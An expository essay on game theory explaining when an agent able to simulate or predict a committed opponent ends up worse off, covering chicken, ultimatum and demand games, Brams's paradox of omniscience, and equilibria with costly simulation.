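# Strategic ignorance: when a stronger agent gains by not simulating a committed weaker one

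## The games, and why information can hurt a player

Strategic ignorance is the practice of declining available information because other people act differently when they know one lacks it. Economists have discussed it since the 1950s, mostly in connection with bargaining. In a newer version of the problem, one agent can predict exactly what the other will do, but the other cannot predict the first. The better predictor comes out ahead in many situations, but in some very simple games it gets the smaller share and would have done better without the ability to predict, or by refusing to use it.

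### Terms

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. When players are unsure what will happen, they judge their options by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by probability. A strategy is a player's plan for the game, which may include choosing actions at random.

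A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Many games have several equilibria, and the definition provides no way to choose among them.

A commitment is a choice its maker can no longer change. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins uses the standard illustration of a driver who rips out the steering wheel and throws it out the window. He adds that a commitment must be observable to influence an opponent, since otherwise anybody could claim to have made one.

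A player who simulates another player, or "looks", learns that player's actual choice before making their own. This is seldom possible with human opponents. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) points out that it may be possible with software, because anyone who holds an AI agent's source code can run it in a sandbox and watch what it does. Simulating provides more than a general idea of how an opponent thinks. A player may know that an opponent always picks the best response and still be unable to compute what that opponent will do in a particular case.

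### Three games

In **Chicken**, two drivers drive at each other, and each must swerve or go straight. Each cell of the table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight, so there are two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, both drivers randomise and go straight one time in ten. At that rate swerving brings −1/10 on average, and going straight brings 9/10 × 1 − 1/10 × 10, which is also −1/10, so neither driver has a reason to change. They crash about once in a hundred meetings.

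**The ultimatum game.** A proposer divides 10 units in whole numbers, offering some to a responder and keeping the rest. If the responder accepts, each gets the share proposed. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who picks the best response to each offer will take 1 unit rather than none, and a proposer who counts on this offers 1. (An offer of 0 leaves the responder with nothing to gain or lose either way.)

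Yet every possible split is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything under 7. The proposer then does best to offer 7, so the responder never has to reject an offer and loses nothing by having the plan. But a proposer might reasonably doubt that the responder would follow through, since rejecting an actual offer of 2 would mean losing 2 units. Committing to the plan would remove that doubt.

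**The demand game.** Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, both players receive what they wrote; otherwise both receive nothing. The best response to a demand is to ask for the rest of the 10, such as 7 against a demand of 3, so every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. Both players demanding 10 is also an equilibrium, because neither can get anything by changing only their own demand.

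Most people who play this game without knowing the other player's claim ask for half. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave a version with $100 to 40 people, and 36 of them claimed $50. He called his samples unscientific, but the result is hardly surprising. Without any other clue, half is the claim each player can expect the other to expect. Once one player knows what the other has written, that expectation is no longer a good reason to claim half.

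### Information for a lone decision maker

Outside games, there is a strong argument for always taking free information. Suppose a prize of 10 lies under one of two cups, and you may pick one. A guess wins 5 on average. A free peek that shows you where the prize is raises that to 10, and a peek that reveals nothing useful leaves it at 5.

The general proof is nearly as short. Let *a\** be the action that looks best before any observation, with expected payoff E[u(a\*)]. Now let the decision maker see an observation *e*, which has probability P(e), and then choose whichever action *a* looks best in its light. The old favourite *a\** is still on the list, so for each *e* the new choice is at least as good as *a\** given *e*. Averaging over everything one might observe gives

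$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\sum_e P(e)\,E[u(a^*)\mid e]\;=\;E[u(a^*)].$$

The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the information, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. The two are equal only when *a\** remains a best choice whatever the information turns out to be.

Philosophers usually credit the result to I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The statistician Leonard Savage explained the intuition by saying that the person is "free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

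The proof requires that looking carries no penalty, and that the decision maker updates beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability and then acts on them. Wheeler argues that even a lone agent can be an exception if its beliefs are ranges of probability rather than single numbers. That exception matters little for the three games above, where the players can assign ordinary probabilities. The condition that matters here is that looking must not change what there is to see. Both sides of the formula use probabilities from the same world. This holds for the cups, because the prize does not move when somebody plans to peek.

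### When another player reacts

Unlike a prize under a cup, an opponent may choose based on what you will know. Their choice may then differ depending on whether you look, so the inequality no longer applies when comparing the two cases.

Wheeler works through a small game by the economist Martin Osborne that shows this with numbers. (The game has one adjustable quantity, set below at the value kindest to the informed player.) There are two equally likely states of the world. Player 2 can play safe or bet on either state. Player 1 can be cautious, which pays 1 whatever happens, or trusting, which pays 2 if Player 2 plays safe and 0 if Player 2 bets. Player 2's payoffs are these:

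| Player 2's action | If Player 1 is trusting | If Player 1 is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 2 | 1 |
| Bet on the right state | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bet on the wrong state | 0 | 0 |

If neither player knows the state, a bet is worth only 1.5 or 0.75 on average, so Player 2 plays safe. Player 1 foresees this and trusts, and both get 2. Now suppose Player 2 learns the state for free, and Player 1 knows that Player 2 has learned it. The right bet beats playing safe in both columns, so Player 2 will bet. Player 1 foresees this and plays cautiously, which leaves Player 2 with 1.5. If Player 2 had learned the state in secret, Player 1 would still have trusted, and Player 2 would have got 3 instead of 2. Player 2 therefore loses because Player 1 knows that Player 2 is informed.

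Osborne's example concerns a fact about the world, but knowing the opponent's move can also hurt a player. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a textbook model of two competing manufacturers. Each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose, for example, that the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the two choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

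Now suppose one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing her own. The leader now produces 6. The follower's best response is 3, and the price falls to 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less than she earned when she couldn't see the leader's output.

She could ignore what she saw and make her usual 4. The price would then drop to 2, and the leader would earn 12, less than the 16 he earned when they moved at the same time. If he had expected that, he would not have produced 6. But once she sees the 6, ignoring it would earn her 8 and responding to it would earn her 9, so she will respond, and he knows it. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that the follower cannot credibly ignore the information. Savage's freedom to ignore an observation protects a player only if her opponent believes she will use it.

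Still, ignorance is not a good policy in general. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) collects examples of almost every pattern: information can benefit all the players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who does not, and it can hurt both. The last pattern also appears in a game in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), where a player can buy a chance of learning the opponent's move. When the information is cheap, the opponent chooses a safe option more often to avoid being exploited, and both do worse. These surprising effects are ruled out only in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and Bassan and colleagues show that even this holds only under certain conditions.

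### Schelling on ignorance in bargaining

Schelling had already emphasized this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his 1960 book. He wrote about bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, and he thought the usual talk of bargaining "skill" was misleading. A bargainer often wins by voluntarily and irreversibly giving up their own freedom of choice, because the other side must then either concede or get nothing.

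He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first binding offer wins. Then he had the parties bargain by letter, so that each might sign a binding offer before hearing of the other's. The advantage may then go to the party who cannot receive mail, provided the other party knows it, because a commitment can't deter someone who hasn't heard of it.

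Another example in the book comes closer to prediction. Two people parachute into unfamiliar country and must meet quickly to be rescued. Each has a map, they cannot communicate, and both dislike walking. Schelling gave this problem to a number of people as a questionnaire. In one variant, A knew where B had landed, B did not know where A had landed, and both knew this. Most people given B's role "smugly sat tight, enjoying their ignorance", and nearly all of those given A's role walked the whole way.

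A's best response is to walk, because B cannot come to A and they won't meet if A stays put. A's knowledge makes the walk possible, and both players know this. Schelling thought it might be better still to own a radio that can send but not receive. Its owner can announce where he is and that he will wait there, and no counterproposal can reach him. In Schelling's domestic example, a wife settles a telephone argument over where to meet for dinner by naming the place and hanging up.

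These tests were informal, and nobody in them had to walk. The parachute case is also easier than chicken because B's ignorance makes it impossible to go to meet A, whereas a blindfolded driver can still swerve. The example shows that the better-informed player can be the one who gives way, but not whether a player who *could* look would gain by choosing not to. That depends partly on whether the opponent can tell that the player hasn't looked.

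### Look, refuse, or follow a rule

From here on, the stronger agent is the player that can compute in advance what the other will do, and the weaker agent is the player that cannot. The weaker agent may still be rich, well armed and clever in every other way, and it may have a good general understanding of how the stronger agent reasons.

In a game of chicken, the stronger agent of such a pair has three options. It can look at what the weaker agent has decided and then choose the best response, which is how Kovařík and colleagues model a simulator. It can refuse to look, and play as an ordinary driver would. Or it can look but follow a policy, a rule chosen before looking that fixes an action for every possible observation, such as "Go straight whatever I see." If the weaker agent foresees this policy, its best response is to swerve, and the stronger agent gets 1. But if the weaker agent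 has already thrown its steering wheel out of the window, the stronger agent loses 10 by following the policy, when it would have lost 1 by swerving.

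## How predicting a commitment makes the stronger agent give way

If the stronger agent always predicts the weaker agent's choice and then picks its best response, the weaker agent can exploit it without being especially clever. The weaker agent needs to know the payoffs and that the stronger agent behaves this way. It can then work out how the stronger agent would reply to each of its options, and pick the option that leads to the best outcome for itself. The stronger agent predicts this choice and gives way, because that is now its best response.

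### Writing down 9

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a demand game example credited to a 2011 post by Slepnev. A human plays against an artificial agent that can fully simulate the human. The human can't simulate the agent and remembers only that it is a very powerful predictor, but that is enough for the human to work out the following table.

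| Human writes | Agent's best response | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | any number | 10 or 0 | 0 |

The human writes 9, the agent foresees this and writes 1, and the human gets nine times as much money. The human doesn't write 10 because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write the 0 that the human would need. If the players could write amounts in cents, the human could ask for $9.99 and leave the agent one cent.

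The agent in this example follows updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version that searches for mathematical proofs of what each possible policy would lead to, and this version still writes 1. They find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage.

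One reader of a forum post about the example, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that the human must be a perfect predictor too, because the human correctly foresaw the 1. The post's author replied that running a program differs from reasoning abstractly about how a program of that kind must behave. The human's forecast works only because this opponent reliably finds the best response. Against a poor predictor, the human would have no idea which number to expect.

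As another reader pointed out, the human made a move, not a binding commitment. But the agent knows the move before making its own, so the effect is the same as if the human had shown the number and left the room. A commitment has to be shown to an ordinary opponent, but a private decision can work just as well against an agent that predicts it.

It also helps that the human has no reason to reconsider, since 9 is the best the human can do once the agent has written 1. This isn't true in every game. The leading manufacturer in the earlier example produces 6 units to hold his competitor to 3, but against 3 he would earn more by producing 4.5. He needs a real commitment because, if he were free to change his mind, a competitor who could simulate him would predict the 4.5.

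### Chicken and the ultimatum game

In chicken, a weaker driver who plans to swerve gets −1, because the stronger driver foresees it and goes straight. If the weaker driver plans to go straight, the stronger driver foresees that and swerves, which gives the weaker driver 1. The weaker driver therefore goes straight, and the stronger driver gets −1. The stronger driver would average −1/10 if neither could predict the other and both randomised.

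The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the stronger driver predicts the weaker driver's move correctly with probability *q* and always acts on the prediction. If the weaker driver goes straight, he gets 1 with probability *q* and −10 otherwise, for an average of 11*q* − 10. If he swerves, he gets −1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of −*q*. Going straight is better for him if *q* is above 5/6, or about 83%.

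The threshold is this high because the payoff from a crash is so low. The forum post describes a demand game with 3 dollars to share, in which the weaker player asks for either 1 or 2. Asking for 1 pays 1 whatever the other player does. Asking for 2 pays 2*q* on average, so it is better whenever the predictor is right more than half the time.

In the ultimatum game, let the stronger agent be the proposer, and suppose the responder has fixed a minimum of 8. A proposer who can read this minimum compares offering 8 and keeping 2 with offering less and getting nothing, so she offers 8. (The responder could have held out for 9, which would still leave her 1.)

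A proposer who couldn't read the minimum would probably have offered 5 or less, and both players would have got nothing. So once the responder has fixed the minimum at 8, being able to read it is worth 2 units to her. But he would be unlikely to have fixed it at 8 if he hadn't expected her to read it. Against a proposer who can't read it, a minimum of 8 would usually leave him with nothing, and he would do better to accept what she offers.

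One reader of the forum post suggested that a proposer with perfect foresight might refuse to make the offer, to punish the responder for his greed. But then she cares about something besides her share. If she dislikes rewarding him so much that she would rather get nothing than keep 2 units on his terms, the two are playing a game with different payoffs.

The effect also depends on which agent makes the offer. If the stronger agent is the responder, simulating the proposer only tells her about an offer she would see anyway.

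### The general formula

Call the stronger agent player 1 and the weaker agent player 2. Let *a* and *b* be their actions, u₁(a, b) and u₂(a, b) their payoffs, and br₁(b) player 1's best response to *b*. The weaker agent chooses

$$b^* = \arg\max_b\, u_2(br_1(b),\, b),$$

and the stronger agent receives

$$u_1(br_1(b^*),\, b^*).$$

Economists call this the Stackelberg solution, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it to analyse a leading firm and its follower. To apply it, the weaker agent needs to know br₁, which is how the stronger agent would respond to each action. It doesn't need to know how the stronger agent chooses that response or makes its predictions.

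If the stronger agent has a single best response to each action, the weaker agent does at least as well by committing as it would in any Nash equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. It could commit to its action in that equilibrium, and the stronger agent would respond with its own equilibrium action.

The stronger agent has a much weaker guarantee. It gets the highest payoff possible against *b\**, but the weaker agent chose *b\** for its own benefit. The stronger agent is guaranteed only the smallest value of max_a u₁(a, b) over all actions *b*. In chicken, it gets this minimum, which is −1.

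### When prediction helps

The same formula can also leave the stronger agent better off. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Say the stronger agent wins a penny if the sides match and loses one if they don't. When neither can predict the other, both do best to choose at random, and they break even on average. A player who knows which side the other will show wins every time. The weaker agent gets −1 whichever side it commits to, so it has nothing to gain by committing. (Knowing only that the opponent will toss a fair coin, and not how it will land, would be no use.)

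Prediction can also help both players. Suppose the stronger agent decides whether to make a loan and the weaker agent decides whether to repay it. Without a loan, both get 0. With a loan, each gets 1 if the borrower repays, but if he keeps the money, he gets 2 and the lender loses 1. An ordinary lender expects him to keep the money, so she doesn't lend. A lender who can predict him lends only if he is going to repay, so he does best to commit to repaying, and both get 1 instead of 0.

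Prediction also makes no difference in some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. Defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A stronger agent that always picks its best response will therefore defect whatever the weaker agent commits to, so the weaker agent defects too.

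The table compares these cases, with the stronger agent's payoff first.

| Game | Neither predicts | Stronger agent predicts | Change for the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, minimum of 8 | 9, 1 | 2, 8 | −7 |
| Demand game | 5, 5 | 1, 9 | −4 |
| Chicken | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 | −0.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | +1 |
| Loan | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | +1 |

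For the demand game, the table assumes that players who can't predict each other split the money evenly, as most people do. The ultimatum row assumes that, without prediction, the responder would accept any positive offer.

Prediction hurts the stronger agent only if two conditions hold. First, the stronger agent's best response must depend on what the weaker agent does, since otherwise the weaker agent can't influence it. Second, the response the weaker agent most wants must leave the stronger agent with less than it would have got without predicting. Prediction does not hurt the stronger agent in matching pennies, where it never responds in a way the weaker agent likes, or in the loan game, where the response the borrower wants is also good for the lender.

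### Brams's paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams reached the same problem through theology. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (Brams, 1983) considers games between an ordinary person and a superior being who knows in advance what the person will choose. A person who knows this can go straight in a game of chicken, and the being has to swerve to avoid a crash. Brams called this the paradox of omniscience.

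Brams also looked for other games with this feature among those in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), without ties. There are 78 such games if those that differ only in how the players and actions are labeled count as one. In chicken and five others, the being's omniscience leads to the outcome that is best for the person and less than best for the being. Brams adds the condition that neither player has a dominant strategy associated with that outcome, which means that the being's omniscience, and the person's awareness of it, are needed to guarantee the result.

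These conditions are enough to reconstruct the list. If neither player has a dominant strategy, the game has either two equilibria without randomising or none. If it has none, the being would want to switch away from the person's best outcome, so predicting the person's choice can't lead it there. If it has two, each player's best outcome is one of them, and the paradox arises when the players' best outcomes are different equilibria.

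In the table below, "insisting" means choosing the action from one's own favourite equilibrium, and "yielding" means choosing the other action. The being's rank comes first.

| Game | Being insists, person yields | Person insists, being yields | Both yield | Both insist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Two people at a narrow door | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A couple choosing an evening out | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
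| Fourth game | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Fifth game | 4, 2 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Sixth game | 4, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |

The couple in the third game prefer different events but would rather go out together. If both insist, each goes alone to their own favourite event, and if both yield, each goes alone to the other's favourite, which is worse. In all six games, the person insists, and the being foresees this and yields.

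However, a partner can gain from being able to predict the other even when it gets less than its best outcome. Suppose that an evening together is worth 2 at one's own favourite event and 1 at the other event, and an evening alone is worth 0. If neither partner can predict the other and they randomise as in the equilibrium, they often miss each other, and each gets only 2/3 on average. A partner who can predict gets 1, which is half of what the other partner gets but more than 2/3.

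In all six games, when both players randomise in equilibrium, yielding and insisting give the being the same average payoff. It therefore gets what it would get by always yielding to a person who sometimes yields and sometimes insists. When the being can predict, it yields to a person who always insists. So prediction makes it worse off than randomising only if a player who yields would prefer the other to yield too. This condition holds in chicken, where a driver who swerves would like the other to swerve too. It fails in the second, third and fourth games. It also fails for the being in the last two games as the table shows them, but would hold if the being and the person swapped places.

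Without prediction, the players might not have randomised. If custom or reputation would have led them to the being's favourite equilibrium, the ability to predict leaves the being worse off in all six games.

Brams mentions two further games in which the person gets their second-best outcome and the being does worse, although another outcome would be better for both. (He prints the ranks of the first outcome as (3, 2), but his description fits only if the being gets 2 and the person 3.) This is one game that fits:

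| | Person chooses left | Person chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Being chooses top** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Being chooses bottom** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither player can predict the other, the person chooses left, which is better for them in both rows. The being responds with bottom and gets its best outcome. But if the person knows that the being will foresee their choice, they are choosing between bottom left, which ranks 2 for them, and top right, which ranks 3. So they choose right, and the being gets its second-worst outcome.

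Without prediction, this game has only one equilibrium, so the harm from prediction doesn't depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Both players prefer top left to the result they get, but they can't reach it because the being would switch to bottom whenever it foresaw left.

### Brams's way out, and Jordan's objection

Brams proposed to resolve the paradox by letting the players continue after their first choices. Those choices then determine only a starting position, from which the players can make moves and countermoves. He later developed this approach into what he calls the theory of moves. In the preface to the second edition of *Superior Beings*, the book that contains the chapter, Brams (2007) calls this kind of game theory "nonstandard".

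Macmillan Learning's textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* explains the rules. Either player may begin by switching to their other action. The players then take turns until one decides not to switch or play returns to the starting position. They receive payoffs only for the final position. Before moving, they reason backwards from the last possible move.

Suppose a game of chicken starts with the weaker driver going straight and the stronger driver swerving. The stronger driver can switch to going straight, which puts them on course for a crash. On his turn, the weaker driver gets his worst outcome if he stays on course and his second-worst if he swerves, so he swerves. The stronger driver now has her best outcome and makes no further move. Going straight at the start has therefore led the weaker driver to the equilibrium he wanted to avoid.

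If both drivers start by swerving, neither will change course, because the other could respond in the same way. If both start by going straight, each waits for the other to swerve first, because whoever does gets the worse deal. A driver who looks ahead therefore does best to start by swerving. If the other driver also swerves, she ends up with an outcome ranked 3, instead of the 2 she would get by going straight. If the other goes straight, she ends up with a 4, and going straight couldn't get her a better outcome. So both drivers swerve, and the stronger driver's foresight does her no harm.

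Brams applies the same idea to the other five games. The player who hasn't got their best outcome can reach the equilibrium they prefer by moving through an outcome that is bad for both players.

This argument might apply to two governments that can escalate a conflict and still back down. It fits the original game of chicken badly, because the stronger driver's countermove takes both cars through the position in which they crash. Under the rules, this does no harm as long as nobody stops there. The weaker driver must also still be able to steer. If he has thrown away his steering wheel, the countermove kills them both. Brams himself describes a second paradox, which affects six games and which moves may not resolve.

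In *Game theory and omniscience*, the philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023) rejects the way out, arguing that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games". He concludes that omniscience is a strategic liability in some games, and that at least one other divine property is too. But he also points out that an omniscient player could not fall into a paradox of altruism, in which players who each try to do what is best for the others leave everyone worse off.

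In a normal-form game, each player chooses a strategy once, and the two strategies together determine the outcome. If this is what Jordan means by a normal game, his conclusion is hard to avoid, because Brams's solution depends on moves that such a game doesn't contain. The demand game ends when both players have written down their numbers, so an agent that has written 1 against a 9 has no countermove.

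## When simulating is optional and has a cost

So far the stronger agent has had to predict the weaker one. In practice, running another agent's program is optional and takes time and money. Kovařík and colleagues model this by adding one action for player 1 to an ordinary two-player game. At a cost *c*, she can learn what player 2 will do and play the best response. Player 2 gets no new actions and can't tell whether player 1 has used hers. The enlarged game still has Nash equilibria, so we can work out whether player 1 would use the new action and whether having it benefits her.

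Their main example is a trust game much like the loan game above. Alice has $100,000 in the bank and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage it. If the assistant is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it steals, she loses everything and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice expects theft, so she leaves her money in the bank. Bobble then shares some source code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it will do.

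If Bobble were always honest, Alice would save the $7,000 it costs to check and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would steal. In the new equilibrium, Bobble's assistant therefore steals 7% of the time, and Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which she leaves her money in the bank, remains. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation makes a similar improvement possible whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle.

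### What a look is worth

Suppose player 2 chooses action *b* with probability σ(b). The value of information of simulating is

$$V(\sigma)=\sum_b \sigma(b)\,\max_a u_1(a,b)\;-\;\max_a \sum_b \sigma(b)\,u_1(a,b).$$

The first term is player 1's average payoff if she can fit her reply to each action, and the second is her best average payoff if she must use the same reply to all of them. In the prize-under-a-cup example, the terms are 10 and 5. *V* is never negative because the formula holds player 2's behaviour fixed.

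Simulating therefore gives player 1 the best payoff she could get without simulating, plus *V*, minus *c*. She simulates if *V* is greater than *c* and doesn't if it is less, so if she simulates only some of the time, the two must be equal. In the trust game, checking saves Alice $100,000 in the 7% of cases where the assistant would steal. That is an average saving of $7,000 per check, which equals the cost of each check.

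An equilibrium of the original game survives, with player 1 not looking, exactly when *c* is at least the value of looking at player 2's strategy in that equilibrium. If player 2 isn't randomising, that value is zero, because player 1 already expects the action she would see. The equilibrium then survives for any *c* ≥ 0.

When *c* is negative, player 1 receives a subsidy for simulating. Simulating is then better than any other option, whatever player 2 does, so she always simulates. She becomes the follower in a Stackelberg game, with player 2 as the leader. An agent designed to simulate every opponent is in the same position, but without the subsidy.

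### A free ability that leaves its owner worse off

Kovařík and colleagues call the following example the commitment game. Player 1 chooses the row and is the one who can simulate.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 plays Left, which is better for him in both rows. Player 1 replies with Down and gets 2.

Now suppose player 1 can simulate player 2 for free, and he expects her to do so. If he plays Left, she will play Down, and he will get 1. If he plays Right, she will play Up, and he will get 2. So he plays Right, and she gets 1 instead of 2. She has no reason to stop simulating, because Up is her best reply to Right whether she simulates or not. The option to simulate has therefore made possible an equilibrium that is worse for her.

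The old equilibrium still exists, but it is no longer trembling-hand perfect, meaning that it doesn't survive if players occasionally choose an action by mistake. If player 2 might play Right by mistake, player 1 does better by simulating than by playing Down without simulating. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if simulation is free and no single action is a best response to everything, player 1 always simulates in every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

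A small positive cost preserves the old equilibrium if mistakes are rare enough, but it doesn't eliminate the bad one. If *c* is between 0 and 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while player 2 plays Right with probability 1 − *c*/2. Player 1 gets 1 − *c*/2 on average, and player 2 still gets 2.

In another of their examples, the ability to simulate hurts both sides. Player 1 invites player 2 to join a startup that would earn each of them 100, and player 2 would keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. Player 1 wouldn't try to guess the password, because a wrong guess would send her to jail. But if she could cheaply simulate player 2 choosing it, she would steal the money. He foresees this and turns down the invitation.

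### Chicken at different prices

In chicken, let the stronger driver choose the row. The third row is her new action.

| | Weaker driver swerves | Weaker driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| **Simulate** | 1 − *c*, −1 | −1 − *c*, 1 |

Let *q* be the probability that the weaker driver goes straight. If *q* is below 1/10, the stronger driver does best to go straight when she doesn't look. Looking raises her payoff from −10 to −1 whenever he goes straight, so it is worth 9*q* on average. If *q* is above 1/10, she does best to swerve when she doesn't look. Looking then raises her payoff by 1 whenever he swerves, so it is worth 1 − *q* on average. Looking is most valuable at *q* = 1/10, where it is worth 0.9.

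He goes straight just as often in the original randomised equilibrium, so that equilibrium survives only if simulating costs at least 0.9. The two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight survive at any cost of zero or more.

When *c* is between 0 and 0.9, there is a third equilibrium. The stronger driver simulates with probability *s* and otherwise goes straight without simulating. The weaker driver gets −1 if he swerves, since she then goes straight in either case. If he goes straight, he gets 1 when she has simulated and −10 when she hasn't, for an average of 11*s* − 10. He is indifferent between the two when *s* = 9/11. She is willing to randomise only if simulating and going straight without simulating give her the same average payoff. Simulating improves her payoff by 9 when he goes straight and by nothing when he swerves, so if he goes straight with probability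 *q*, she is indifferent when 9*q* = *c*, or *q* = *c*/9. Her average payoff is then 1 − 11*c*/9, which is better than swerving as long as *c* is below 0.9.

Looking is also worth exactly *c* when *q* = 1 − *c*, but this is not an equilibrium, because she would either look or swerve, and he would rather go straight every time in both cases.

The table shows the stronger driver's payoff in each equilibrium, leaving out the borderline costs of exactly 0 and 0.9.

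| Cost of looking | Weaker driver always swerves | Weaker driver always goes straight | Both randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | no equilibrium | −1 plus the subsidy | no equilibrium |
| Between 0 and 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 11*c*/9 |
| Above 0.9 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 |

In the third equilibrium, the stronger driver looks nine times in eleven, whatever the cost of looking, because that rate makes the weaker driver indifferent between swerving and going straight. The rate doesn't depend on her costs because they don't enter into his payoffs. As the cost falls, he goes straight less often. Kovařík and colleagues show that, in general, the simulator's strategy stays constant as the cost *c* changes, while the other player's strategy changes in proportion to *c*, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibria change.

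In this equilibrium, the stronger driver gets 0.89 on average if looking costs 0.09, compared with −0.1 when both drivers randomise and neither can look. The weaker driver gets −1. She doesn't look two times in eleven, which keeps him from going straight more often. They crash about once in 550 meetings.

But there is also an equilibrium in which he always goes straight and she always swerves, and it is the only equilibrium when simulation is subsidised. The loss described in the previous section can therefore occur when simulation is optional and has a positive cost, and must occur when simulation is compulsory or subsidised. If the cost is exactly zero, the stronger driver's favourite outcome is still technically an equilibrium, but she does better to simulate if there is even the slightest chance that the other driver will make a mistake.

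Kovařík and colleagues briefly discuss chicken and similar games, and conclude that a subsidy might be bad, neutral or good for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. They say it could be good because the randomised equilibrium is worse for both players than either of the others. This is true of the couple choosing an evening out, but not of chicken, where a driver gets −0.1 by randomising and −1 by giving way. If the drivers would otherwise have randomised, the stronger driver would need a subsidy of more than 0.9 to come out ahead.

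### When a leader's move is hard to see

Economists had already studied costly and unreliable observation from the leader's side. A game from an experiment by Huck and Müller shows the problem. The leader chooses left or right, and then the follower also chooses left or right. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
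| **Leader goes left** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader goes right** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always does best to match the leader. If she can't see his choice, the leader goes right, which gives him more whatever she does, and he gets 3.20. If she can see it, he goes left, she matches him, and he gets 4.80.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower sees the leader's move with a little noise. Suppose her report of his move is wrong one time in a hundred, and both players are certain that he will go left. If the report comes back "right", she will conclude that it is wrong and go left anyway. He can then go right without changing her move and collect 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which he always goes left. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one they would have if she saw nothing, and he loses the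 whole advantage of moving first. The same holds even if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

Vardy (2004) showed in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* that a small fee for observing the leader's move has the same effect. A follower who is certain of what the leader has done won't pay to see it. The leader knows this, so he has no reason to do what she expects.

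In both cases, the leader can recover his advantage by being slightly unpredictable. If reports are wrong with probability ε, there is an equilibrium in which he goes left with probability 1 − ε. A report of "right" is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower can't dismiss it as an error. She always goes left after a report of "left", and goes left after a report of "right" with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), or about 49% if ε is 1%. As ε shrinks, the outcome approaches the one with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens proved in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the game Bagwell analysed always has an equilibrium like this when the noise is small, and gave reasons to expect players to choose it.

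The commitment game above works the same way when looking carries a fee *c*. Player 2 plays Left with probability *c*/2, just often enough to make looking worth the fee. He still gets 2, as much as if player 1 always looked.

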